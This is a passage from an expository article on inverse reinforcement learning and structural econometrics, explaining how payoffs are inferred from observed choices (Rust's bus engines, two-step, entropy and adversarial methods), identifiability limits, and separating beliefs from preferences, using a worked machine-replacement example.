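The first two rows look odd because Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines sooner. The inferred costs suggest he did this because he thought the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast. Rust converted the estimates into dollars using the actual price of a replacement. For the newer buses, the estimated replacement cost was 11.73 units and the actual price was $9,499, so a unit was worth about $810.

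Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, by comparing this model with one in which the discount factor is zero. The forward-looking model fitted better. Chance would produce such a difference about 3% of the time for the newer buses and about 5% for the 1975 buses. But this evidence depended on the assumed shape of the cost curve. When Rust allowed operating costs to follow any curve, the two models fitted exactly as well as each other. His remaining argument for a high discount factor was that a value of zero implied an implausibly steep rise in costs.

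The assumption that the shocks were independent from month to month was also doubtful. A test found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses but rejected it for the newer ones. Very few engines had run more than 300,000 miles, so several cost curves fitted about equally well but implied different behaviour with old engines, from a sharply rising chance of replacement to a falling one. Rust showed Zurcher the alternatives and asked which best described his behaviour. Zurcher chose those in which the chance of replacement levelled off at 7 or 8% per month. His answer helped Rust settle on the final model, so even this founding example did not infer payoffs from behaviour alone.

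Rust wanted the payoffs to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. Prices had barely changed during the period, so he could not tell from the records alone how Zurcher would respond to a different price.

### Estimating payoffs without solving for the optimum

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the forward problem for every guess. The nested fixed point algorithm solves it to work out how the decision maker will behave in future, but a long record of past behaviour already contains this information. The observer can measure how often people take each action in each state, then calculate how valuable each state must be to someone who behaves that way.

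The machine example is simple enough to infer the payoffs by hand. Suppose a very long logbook shows that the owner replaces 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones, and that a good machine wears out 20% of the time. The observer must infer the cost $C$ of keeping a worn machine and the cost $R$ of a new one, knowing that $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, that keeping a good machine costs nothing, and that $R$ doesn't depend on the state of the old machine.

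For any action, $V(s)=Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$. Replacing has the same $Q$ in both states, because it costs the same and leads to the same new machine. The difference in value between a good machine and a worn one is therefore

$$V(\text{good})-V(\text{worn})=\log\frac{0.42}{0.065}=1.87$$

Keeping a good machine saves $R$, but brings a 20% chance of having a worn machine next period. Replacing a worn machine costs $R$, but saves $C$ and guarantees a good machine. Setting these advantages equal to the observed log-odds gives two equations:

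$$R-0.9\times0.2\times1.87=\log\frac{0.935}{0.065}=2.67,\qquad C-R+0.9\times1.87=\log\frac{0.42}{0.58}=-0.32$$

The solution is $R=3$ and $C=1$, which are the true costs. The observer didn't need to calculate an optimal strategy, but did need to know that keeping a good machine costs nothing and that $R$ is the same in both states. Without such restrictions, many different payoff functions would fit the logbook perfectly.

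In larger problems, the *two-step estimator* follows the same logic. The economist writes the payoff function as a weighted sum of known features, such as mileage and price. The first step estimates the choice frequencies and transition probabilities from the data. The economist uses these estimates to calculate, only once, how much of each feature every action will bring over time. The second step finds the weights that make the softmax rule fit the data best.

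The weak point is the first step, estimating choice frequencies. An action that never occurs in some state has an estimated frequency of zero, which has no logarithm. Zeng and colleagues warn that poor frequency estimates, which are likely when there are many states, can badly bias the payoffs. To remedy this, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed in 2002 using the estimated payoffs to calculate better choice probabilities, estimating the payoffs again, and repeating. If this converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm applied to the same choices.

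### Maximum causal entropy

In computer science, Brian Ziebart and colleagues published a method called *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* in 2010. A programmer first chooses features of behaviour that might matter, such as how often the owner keeps a worn machine and how often the owner buys a new one. Many strategies would produce the same discounted totals of these features as the demonstrator's behaviour. The method picks the most random of these strategies, on the principle that an observer shouldn't assume any regularity that the data don't require. "Causal" means that only the randomness of the decisions counts. An earlier version also counted the randomness of the environment, which made the modelled decision maker too fond of risk.

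The algorithm starts by guessing the weight of each feature in the payoff function. It solves the soft Bellman equation to find the strategy that matches those weights, and calculates how much of each feature the strategy would accumulate. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the demonstrator's total for that feature and the strategy's. For example, if the real owner keeps worn machines less often than the model predicts, the next guess lowers the payoff from keeping them. The algorithm repeats these steps until the totals match.

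Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that this is the nested fixed point algorithm in another form. When payoffs are a weighted sum of features, the gap between the totals is exactly the direction in which Rust's likelihood rises fastest. Both algorithms therefore search for the same weights and solve a forward problem at every step. They also need the same inputs: the features, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Sanghvi and colleagues also showed that the two-step estimator solves an approximate version of the same problem.

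Rawat and Rust call the entropy method "nearly isomorphic" to the econometric model. Economists mostly want to use the results to predict the effects of a new tax or price, while computer scientists mostly want to use them to build a machine that can drive or handle objects. Ziebart's group applied an earlier version of the entropy method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted almost 80% of the trips held back for testing.

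In both fields, solving the forward problem (finding the best strategy for given payoffs) at every step takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues reduce it by improving the strategy only slightly before each change to the estimated payoffs, so that the two estimates improve together. Their main algorithm requires an environment that is known or that the program can sample from as it runs.

### Adversarial methods

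*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, trains two programs against each other. The first, the imitator, is a strategy trained to behave like the demonstrator. The second, the discriminator, estimates whether each step came from the demonstrator or the imitator. Reinforcement learning rewards the imitator for steps that the discriminator wrongly attributes to the demonstrator, and the discriminator then trains on the improved imitation.

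A perfect discriminator would tell the programmer how to copy the demonstrator, but not why the demonstrator acted that way. Fu and colleagues therefore built the discriminator around a score with two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

The softmax rule explains the form of the score. With $\sigma=1$, the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, this equals $r(s,a)+\beta V(s')-V(s)$, which has the same form as the score. Ideally, then, training makes $h$ match the value function and $g$ match the payoff function.

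The method doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities, but the imitator needs a real or simulated environment to practise in. The proof that $g$ recovers the payoffs, up to a constant, also requires that the environment has no randomness and that payoffs depend only on the state. Neither condition holds for the machine, which wears out at random and costs money to replace. When payoffs depend on actions, part of the payoff can end up in $h$, and part of the future value in $g$.

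Economists have borrowed the method and added the missing information by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. The state includes the text of the chapters, which a neural network processes. To separate the pleasure of a chapter from the hope of better ones later, the researchers assumed that a reader who quits the story gets a payoff of zero from then on. They then used the estimated payoffs to compare ways of charging for chapters.

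### Learning from recorded transitions

The instalments also show why researchers want to avoid transition probabilities. Nobody knows how to write down the probability of every possible next chapter, whereas the machine has only one unknown probability. Some recent estimators work directly from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They are "model-free" in the same sense as Q-learning, and need no simulator or further interaction with the environment.

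Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) adapted the two-step estimator in this way. The original method averages over all possible next states to find how much of each feature an action will bring. They approximate these totals with a weighted sum of simple functions, choosing the weights so that the total predicted for each recorded state agrees as closely as possible with what happened next. A further step corrects the payoffs for errors in this approximation. The researcher still has to supply the features, the discount factor and the simple functions. According to Rawat and Rust, the method is less precise than the nested fixed point algorithm when the economist knows the correct form of the transition probabilities, but can do better when those probabilities are complicated.

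*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) uses two neural networks instead. One estimates $Q(s,a)$, and the other estimates the average value of the next state. The payoff is the first estimate minus the discount factor times the second.

The second network estimates the average outcome, so that the program can subtract random variation from its error. After the owner keeps a good machine, the next state is sometimes good and sometimes worn, so no single record matches the average. A program that minimised its squared error on individual records would distort $Q$ to reduce this variation as well. The researchers prove that their algorithm, GLADIUS, converges to the right answer if the networks are flexible enough to represent it. They assume that the decision maker follows the softmax strategy and that the payoff of one action in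 each state is already known.

Both methods also use recorded transitions in place of decision makers' beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that this amounts to assuming rational expectations.

Suppose the owner of the machine wrongly believes that good machines wear out half the time. If a new machine costs this owner about 3.5 and keeping a worn one costs about 1.5, the owner will replace 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones. Real machines still wear out 20% of the time, so this owner's logbook looks the same as that of an owner with correct beliefs and costs of 3 and 1. Given the same restrictions as before, a model-free estimator would report costs of 3 and 1 for both owners. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error for the owner with the wrong belief.

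### Google Maps

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues at Google Maps. They used 110 million trips to estimate a payoff function with 360 million parameters that describes how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide.

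Most of the decision problem was fixed in advance. A road map supplies the places where a traveller can be and the turns available at each one. It also makes the environment predictable, because someone who turns into a street reliably ends up on it. People had to choose the rule that connects preferences to behaviour. Given all this, the algorithm had to find the payoffs.

Rawat and Rust give a similar explanation for the success of a smaller study of taxi routes in Shanghai. A driver's choice at each point in the road network fully determined where the taxi went next, and the researchers only wanted to match the routes that drivers had taken, so they didn't have to predict what drivers would do under new conditions.

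## If the beliefs are known, does behaviour fix the payoffs?

An observer who knows everything about the machine's owner except the payoffs cannot identify the payoffs, even with an endless logbook. Economists call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Here the assumptions are that the owner's beliefs are correct, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner follows the softmax rule with $\sigma=1$.

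Behaviour alone does not fix the payoffs, because a strategy contains fewer numbers than a payoff function. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a payoff function has $|S||A|$ numbers. A strategy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves the observer one number short per state. The machine has four payoffs, but the logbook gives only two numbers, the shares of worn machines (42%) and good machines (6.5%) that the owner replaces. Zurcher's buses, with 90 mileage intervals and two actions, have 180 payoffs and 90 replacement rates. The earlier calculation recovered the machine's true costs only because two assumptions about the payoffs supplied the two missing numbers.

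Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover a quadratic cost function from optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust credit the negative answer for the general case to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

### Payoffs that imply the same behaviour

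Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and use it to build a new payoff function:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)-h(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$$

The payoff functions $r$ and $r_h$ are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they imply exactly the same behaviour in the data. To see this, add up the extra terms along any sequence of states:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\beta^t\big[\beta h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big]=-h(s_0)$$

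The $\beta h(s_1)$ from the first period cancels the $-\beta h(s_1)$ from the second, and so on for ever, which leaves only $-h(s_0)$. The decision maker cannot change the state they start in, so every strategy's total payoff changes by the same amount and the best strategy stays the same. Softmax behaviour is also unchanged, because $Q(s,a)$ changes by $-h(s)$ for every action in a state and the softmax rule depends only on differences in $Q$ between actions.

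The function $h$ works like a fair loan. If $h(\text{worn})=-2$, the owner receives an extra 2 in every period when the machine is worn, but pays 1.8 in the period before. At a discount factor of 0.9, paying 1.8 now for 2 next period is an even exchange, so the owner has no reason to act differently.

For softmax behaviour, these are the only observationally equivalent payoff functions, as Kang explains in a restatement of Magnac and Thesmar's result. Cao and colleagues describe the same set in another way. Choose any values $v(s)$ for the states, however strange. Exactly one payoff function then produces both the observed strategy and those values:

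$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

This leaves one free number per state, which matches the count. If the decision maker never randomises, the observer knows even less, because the record shows which action is best but not by how much. If every payoff is zero, every strategy is optimal, so zero payoffs fit any record.

Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives the simplest solution, $r=\log\pi$. For the machine's owner, the payoffs would be −0.07 for keeping a good machine, −2.73 for replacing it, −0.54 for keeping a worn one and −0.87 for replacing it. These payoffs reproduce the choice frequencies in the logbook exactly, but only because they restate those frequencies as preferences. Every state has the same value, so an owner with these payoffs would have no reason to look ahead, and would still replace 42% of worn machines however quickly new ones wore out.

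### A rival set of payoffs for the machine

Other solutions are harder to spot. Setting $h(\text{good})=0$ and $h(\text{worn})=-2$ gives these payoffs:

| State | Action | True payoff | Extra terms | Rival payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 × (−2) = −0.36 | −0.36 |
| good | replace | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| worn | keep | −1 | 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 | −0.8 |
| worn | replace | −3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 |

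The rival payoffs describe a different but believable owner, who pays a small running cost for a good machine and can replace a worn one cheaply. Without payoff shocks, both owners keep good machines and replace worn ones, and replacing a worn machine is better than keeping it by 0.29 in both cases. With shocks, both replace 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones.

Now suppose new machines come from a worse supplier, and the chance that a good one wears out rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With the true payoffs, a new machine is no longer worth its price. Keeping a worn machine for ever has a value of −10, and replacing it once lowers the value to −10.59. With the rival payoffs, keeping a worn machine for ever has a value of −8, while replacing machines whenever they wear out raises it to −6.26. The two payoff functions now lead to opposite decisions about a worn machine. An owner who starts with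 a good machine and follows advice based on the rival payoffs would get a value of −10.52 instead of −8.44, measured with the true payoffs.

The mistake comes from the −0.36 for keeping a good machine, which equals 0.9 × 0.2 × (−2) and so includes the old wear-out rate of 0.2. At the new rate, it would have been −1.08. Ng, Harada and Russell avoided this problem by attaching the extra terms to the state that the decision maker reaches. In the example, the owner would pay 1.8 each time a machine wore out, and so would pay more often if machines wore out more often. They proved that such terms leave the optimal strategies unchanged in every environment. But an observer who fits a payoff to each state and action cannot tell how much of the −0.36 is a running cost and how much stands for the risk of wear.

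### Restricting the form of the payoffs

Economists most often respond by assuming that the payoffs follow a formula with few unknowns. Rust, for example, assumed a straight line for operating costs, which left him only two numbers to estimate from 90 replacement rates. Estimates made this way are no more reliable than the formula. Rust found that his evidence that Zurcher looked ahead also depended on the formula he chose.

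Machine learning researchers sometimes assume that payoffs depend only on the state and not on the action. This assumption can identify the payoffs up to a constant if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Rawat and Rust report that Fu, Luo and Levine demonstrated the benefit with a simulated four-legged robot, which lost the use of two legs after learning from demonstrations. A method that mixed payoffs with the robot's original dynamics failed completely. An adversarial method, which tries to separate the two, produced payoffs that allowed the robot to learn a new crawling gait.

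The assumption that payoffs depend only on the state is wrong for the machine, because replacing it costs money, and here the error could be detected from the logbook. Under that assumption, the owner's only reason to keep a good machine would be the hope that it wears out. The owner replaces good machines so rarely that a worn machine would have to be worth about 15 more than a good one. But the owner's choices with worn machines would require a difference of only about 0.4, so no payoff function that depends only on the state can fit the choices in both states.

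Some researchers instead choose the simplest payoff function that fits. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) illustrate the ambiguity with a person who walks from A to B, who may like B or dislike A. They study payoffs that can change over time, which adds unknowns at every step. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last period to find the payoff function that changes as few times as possible. Another looks for payoffs that depend on a few features, without knowing those features in advance. Both can work well if the real payoffs are simple. But if someone's wishes change often, the first algorithm may find too few changes, and the record of behaviour alone won't reveal the error.

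### Anchor actions

An *anchor action* is an action whose payoff the observer assumes they know in every state. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as are missing. Kang shows how to calculate the rest. Writing $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$, the softmax rule and the Bellman equation together give

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s|s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s')$$

Everything in this equation except $V$ is known, so the observer can solve it for the value of every state. The formula $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a|s)$ then gives the value of every action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the payoff.

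In the machine example, suppose the observer knows that a replacement always costs 3 and uses this as the anchor. The equation then gives values of about −2.7 for a good machine and −4.5 for a worn one, so keeping a worn machine has a $Q$ of about −5.1. Of this, −4.1 is the discounted value of still having a worn machine next period, and the remaining −1 is the true payoff.

The result depends on the anchor being right. If the observer's figure is wrong by the same amount in every state, all the other payoffs shift by that amount. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks replacements are free will conclude that keeping a machine brings the owner a gain of 3 when it is good and 2 when it is worn. These payoffs are wrong, but they still predict the owner's behaviour correctly in every environment, because adding a constant to every payoff never changes which strategy is best.

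Errors that differ between states are more serious. If the observer wrongly believes that the owner receives a scrappage grant of 2 for each worn machine, the observer will set the replacement cost at 3 for a good machine and 1 for a worn one. Calculating the other payoffs correctly from these costs then produces exactly the rival payoff function, which leads to wrong advice about the new supplier.

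An even more natural assumption is that keeping a machine has a payoff of zero in both states. Replacing a worn machine then seems to bring the owner a gain of 1.21. Without shocks, someone with these payoffs would replace worn machines at any wear-out rate.

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that some payoff function with the chosen anchor can represent any observed strategy. Rawat and Rust are concerned with predictions in other environments, which depend on the choice of anchor. A wrong anchor is hard to detect because it fits the logbook exactly as well as the right one, so the observer has to justify the choice with outside evidence, such as a price list.

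Common sense is sometimes enough to choose the anchor, as in Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of readers, where the anchor was quitting the story. Rawat and Rust also mention a more general condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), which requires only a known strategy whose average payoff is zero in every state. This is useful if the observer knows the value of some mixture of actions but not the value of each action separately.

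### Watching the same person in two environments

More data from the same environment doesn't help identify the payoffs, but data from a different environment can. Cao and colleagues proved that if an observer sees softmax behaviour under the same payoffs in two sufficiently different environments, only one payoff function fits the behaviour in both, up to a constant.

In the machine example, suppose the observer has one logbook from when the wear-out rate was 0.2 and another from when it was 0.6. To fit the first logbook, any alternative to the true payoffs must add $0.9\times0.2\times[h(\text{worn})-h(\text{good})]$ to the payoff of keeping a good machine, apart from terms that don't involve the wear-out rate. To fit the second, it must add the same expression with 0.6 in place of 0.2. The other three payoffs require the same $h$ for both logbooks, so both conditions can hold only if $h(\text{worn})=h(\text{good})$,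 which shifts all four payoffs by the same amount. The rival payoffs don't fit the second logbook because, with shocks, they imply that the owner replaces 43% of worn machines at the new wear-out rate, while the logbook records 28%.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data on behaviour. The test arranges the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors in a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent equations in it. The observer can identify the payoffs up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2|S|-1$. The two wear-out rates give a rank of 3, as required for two states. In an experiment on a 100-cell grid, the researchers made the agent's moves more random in one environment than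 in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the true payoffs up to a constant.

Differences in patience can also let us determine the payoffs from behaviour. In the machine example, it would be enough to observe two owners with the same payoffs and wear-out rate but different discount factors.

Finding a suitable second environment is harder. The payoffs must be the same in both, but people who live or work in different conditions often want different things. An observer can instead follow one person through a change, such as the switch to a new supplier, provided that the person adapts to it and still wants the same things. If the owner doesn't notice that machines now wear out faster, the second logbook will be misleading (the next section covers mistaken beliefs).

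Some payoffs remain hidden however many environments the observer sees. Suppose the state also includes the season, and the owner enjoys summer. This adds 5 to the payoff of every action in summer, but it doesn't change the owner's behaviour, because no action can make summer come sooner. Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the state includes a variable that develops independently of everything else, including the decision maker's actions. Many economic models have such variables, including the weather, customer demand and the stock market.

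### How different the environments have to be

The rank test only shows whether unlimited data would identify the payoffs. Suppose the observer has unlimited data for a wear-out rate of 0.2 and is starting to collect data for a second rate. If the second rate is 0.6, the true and rival payoffs imply replacement rates for worn machines of 28% and 43% respectively. About 40 periods with a worn machine are enough to make this gap twice the standard error. If the second rate is 0.21, the pair of environments still passes the rank test, but the implied replacement rates are 41.5% and 42.1%, and the observer needs about 30,000 such periods.

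Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise using geometry. Each environment leaves the observer with a set of payoff functions that fit the behaviour seen there. The sets from two environments can be pictured as flat surfaces that meet at the true payoffs. If the surfaces are almost parallel, a small error in measuring behaviour moves the meeting point a long way. A series of *principal angles* describes how the surfaces lie relative to each other. The first is always zero, because neither environment reveals the constant. The larger the second angle, the better the inferred payoffs work in new environments.

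Similar environments have the advantage that payoffs inferred in one transfer to the others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* summarises the 2024 results as showing that diverse environments allow payoffs to transfer broadly, while strong similarity guarantees this local transfer. For example, payoffs inferred at a wear-out rate of 0.2 should work well at 0.21, even if they are not the true payoffs.

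The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities too, which makes the rank test unreliable. Small random errors can make two identical environments look different, so the estimated matrix may pass when the true one would fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version, in which the matrix has to pass by a margin that depends on how large the errors could be.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly estimates improve with more data when payoffs are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded sequences, so four times as many sequences roughly halve the error. Unlike their 2024 analysis, this one doesn't require the data to cover all states adequately. But they measure errors according to how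 strongly each combination of weights affects the fit. A combination that doesn't affect behaviour adds nothing to this error, so the error can shrink to zero while that combination remains unknown.

### Predictions that survive

Often the observer needs only a *counterfactual prediction* (a prediction of behaviour under conditions that differ from those in the data), not the payoffs themselves. Some of these predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits the data. The table shows the share of worn machines the owner would replace under each of three payoff functions that fit the logbook perfectly.

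| Payoff function | As in the logbook | New machine costs 1 more | Wear-out rate rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true payoffs | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| rival payoffs | 42% | 30% | 43% |
| $r=\log\pi$ | 42% | 30% | 42% |

All three payoff functions predict the same response to the price rise, even though one of them only describes past behaviour. The rise subtracts 1 from the payoff of replacing a machine in each function. The functions still differ only by the terms in $h$, and those terms still cancel because the environment hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to any tax, subsidy or price change of a known amount, provided the observer can convert money into payoff units and the transition probabilities stay the same. The observer can also work out how much worse off the price rise makes the owner, because $h$ shifts the value of each state by the same amount before and after the rise.

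Predictions about percentage changes are less safe. If the government pays half the cost of replacing a worn machine, the subsidy is 1.5 under the true payoffs and 0.5 under the rival payoffs. The observer would have to know the actual price to tell which subsidy is correct.

Rawat and Rust quote a 2021 study by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about counterfactual predictions in general. Predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the assumptions an economist uses to choose one payoff function, but important classes of predictions do not depend on them. An economist can therefore check whether a prediction needs a disputed assumption before defending it.

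Predictions for a new environment can also be correct even when the payoffs can't be identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that payoffs fitted to two environments give the right strategy in a third exactly when observing behaviour in the third would reveal nothing new about the payoffs. They tested this on an agent that crosses a grid while the wind pushes it. The agent can't influence the wind, so no amount of data can identify its payoffs. Once they had demonstrations from four wind patterns, further patterns added no information. The payoffs they recovered were not the true ones, but they produced an optimal strategy under a wind pattern not in the data.

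Their other example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by itself. The model has 400 states, so the rank test requires 799 independent equations. Two environments with different amounts of random variation in productivity supplied only 552. The fitted payoffs still predicted the firm's behaviour when the variation was much larger. When the researchers also assumed that the payoff was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could identify the payoffs exactly. Firms report figures of this kind in their accounts, so the assumption is easier to defend for a firm than a similar one would be for a person.

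### When payoffs depend on competitors

Firms also respond to each other, which creates a further ambiguity. Suppose an airline earns a lot on a route when its rival stays away and little when the rival is there. The airline often has to decide before it knows what the rival will do, so its decisions depend on its average earnings over the rival's possible actions. An airline that earned that average whatever the rival did would make the same decisions.

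Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out what data an economist needs to resolve both ambiguities. Seeing the firm under different transition probabilities helps to separate current profit from future value. Seeing it face rivals who follow different strategies helps to separate the profits it earns against different rival actions. If the profits can take any form, the economist needs both kinds of variation, and no amount of one can replace the other. With $M$ states and $B$ possible combinations of rival actions, identifying the profits up to a constant takes at least two sets of transition probabilities and

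$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

different rival strategies, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two states and one rival with two actions already require three strategies. With five such rivals and a large number of states, the economist needs 33. Assuming that each rival has a separate effect on profits, and that these effects simply add up, reduces the number to seven.

These strategies can satisfy the formula even if they are almost identical. For example, a rival might enter a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502. Liu and Lin warn that "identified is not the same as measured". They calculate that if rivals' strategies vary a tenth as much, measuring the effect of a single rival takes about 100 times as much data, and measuring an effect that appears only when two rivals act together takes about 10,000 times as much. Adding more sets of transition probabilities doesn't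 reduce this requirement.

Liu and Lin checked how much could be learned from real data about competition between American Airlines and Southwest. The data cover 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these combinations, so there is little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent. In the main specification, the data identified 42 of the 48 independent combinations of payoffs. Even for the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs, the range of plausible values was 52.7 units wide, while the full range of American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the range of plausible values to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much information.

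An economist who identified American's payoffs up to a constant could predict its best response to any given strategy by Southwest. Without knowing the constant, the economist still could not work out how profitable American was in absolute terms.

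## Can behaviour separate what someone wants from what they believe?

Suppose Anna and Ben each own a machine like the one in the example, and neither ever replaces it. A worn machine costs each of them 1 per period, and a new one is priced at 3. A replacement costs Anna 5 in total, because she loses work worth 2 while she sets up the new machine. She correctly believes that good machines wear out 20% of the time. Ben loses no work, so a replacement costs him only 3, but he wrongly believes that good machines wear out 60% of the time.

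Given their beliefs, both are right to keep their worn machines. A new machine saves the cost of a worn one now and in every later period until it wears out. If $C$ is the cost of keeping a worn machine, $R$ the cost of a replacement and $b$ the believed wear-out rate, and there are no payoff shocks, it is best never to replace the machine when

$$R>C\left[1+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta(1-b)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is what the owner expects a new machine to save. This is 4.21 for Anna, which is less than 5, and 2.41 for Ben, which is less than 3. In both logbooks, the machine is good for a while and then stays worn.

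Suppose an adviser tells both owners the true wear-out rate. Anna already knew it and changes nothing. Ben, if he trusts the adviser, now expects a new machine to save him 4.21 and starts replacing worn ones. A price cut may be less informative. If the supplier lowers the price by 1, both owners start replacing worn machines, and the observer still can't tell them apart.

The difference matters when advising them. If each starts with a good machine, replacing worn ones would raise the value of Ben's strategy from −6.43 to −4.58 but lower the value of Anna's from −6.43 to −7.63.

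Impatience could also explain the logbook. Clara has Ben's costs and Anna's correct belief, but her discount factor is 0.7, so she expects a new machine to save her only 2.59. She never replaces her machine either, and telling her the true rate makes no difference. The adviser's experiment can therefore expose a false belief, but it can't distinguish high costs from impatience.

### Why choices mix probability and payoff

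The machine problem contains nine numbers: four payoffs, four believed probabilities (one for each row of the original table) and the discount factor. The logbook still provides only two numbers.

Assumptions that were enough to identify the payoffs when the observer knew the owner's beliefs are no longer enough. Take the owner who replaces 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones, with payoff shocks and a discount factor of 0.9. Assume again that keeping a good machine costs nothing and that a replacement costs the same in both states. If the believed wear-out rate $b$ is unknown, the earlier equations give

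$$R=2.67+1.68\,b,\qquad C=0.67+1.68\,b$$

Every $b$ from 0 to 1 gives a pair of costs that fits the logbook exactly. But if the observer learns from a price list that $R$ is 3, then $b$ must be 0.2 and $C$ must be 1. In this example, knowing one payoff is enough to determine the belief, just as knowing the belief was enough to determine the costs.

People weigh each possible outcome by how likely they think it is, so their choices depend on probability and payoff together. Someone who insures a house heavily may think a fire is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it.

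The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have solved this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, that person acts as if maximising expected utility, with only one possible set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if a given prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Without that assumption, an observer can replace the probabilities $p(s)$ with any others, $q(s)$, that rule out the same states, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

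$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x_s,s)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x_s,s)\right]$$

Here $x_s$ is the prize in state $s$. Both sides give every gamble the same expected utility, so we cannot tell from choices among gambles which probabilities the person believes.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage. He imagined a man whose wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss. This doesn't show that he thinks she will probably survive, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious but was willing to accept it until someone found a better theory.

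Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem doesn't depend on strong emotions. In their example, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and someone has no preference about which of these rates must occur for them to win one dollar. If a dollar is worth the same to this person at all three rates, they must consider the rates equally likely. If a yen is worth the same at all three, the same preferences imply probabilities of 41%, 32% and 27%. A dollar and a yen can't both have a constant value while the exchange rate varies, so the inferred beliefs depend on which currency the observer treats as stable.

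The economist Edi Karni has criticised Savage's assumption since the 1980s. Savage's axioms require people to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but people can keep the same order while caring much more about the prizes in one state than in another. In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed supplementing actual choices with hypothetical ones, in which people say what they would prefer if the states had stated probabilities. In the machine example, one could ask Anna and Ben what they would do if they knew the wear-out rate was 20%.

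### Charity towards the decision maker

Philosophers have studied a more general form of this problem. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of several principles Lewis proposed for a correct interpretation, the rationalization principle, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Anna's costs and Ben's belief would each give someone a good reason never to replace a machine, so both satisfy this principle.

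Lewis's principle of charity limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to a person. It says that, as far as possible, we should interpret him as believing and wanting what he ought to, given the life he has led. If an owner has watched hundreds of machines wear out, we should attribute an accurate belief to him and therefore infer high replacement costs. If his only machine wore out within a week, we could reasonably attribute a pessimistic belief instead. Lewis's principles therefore serve the same purpose as identifying assumptions in economics.

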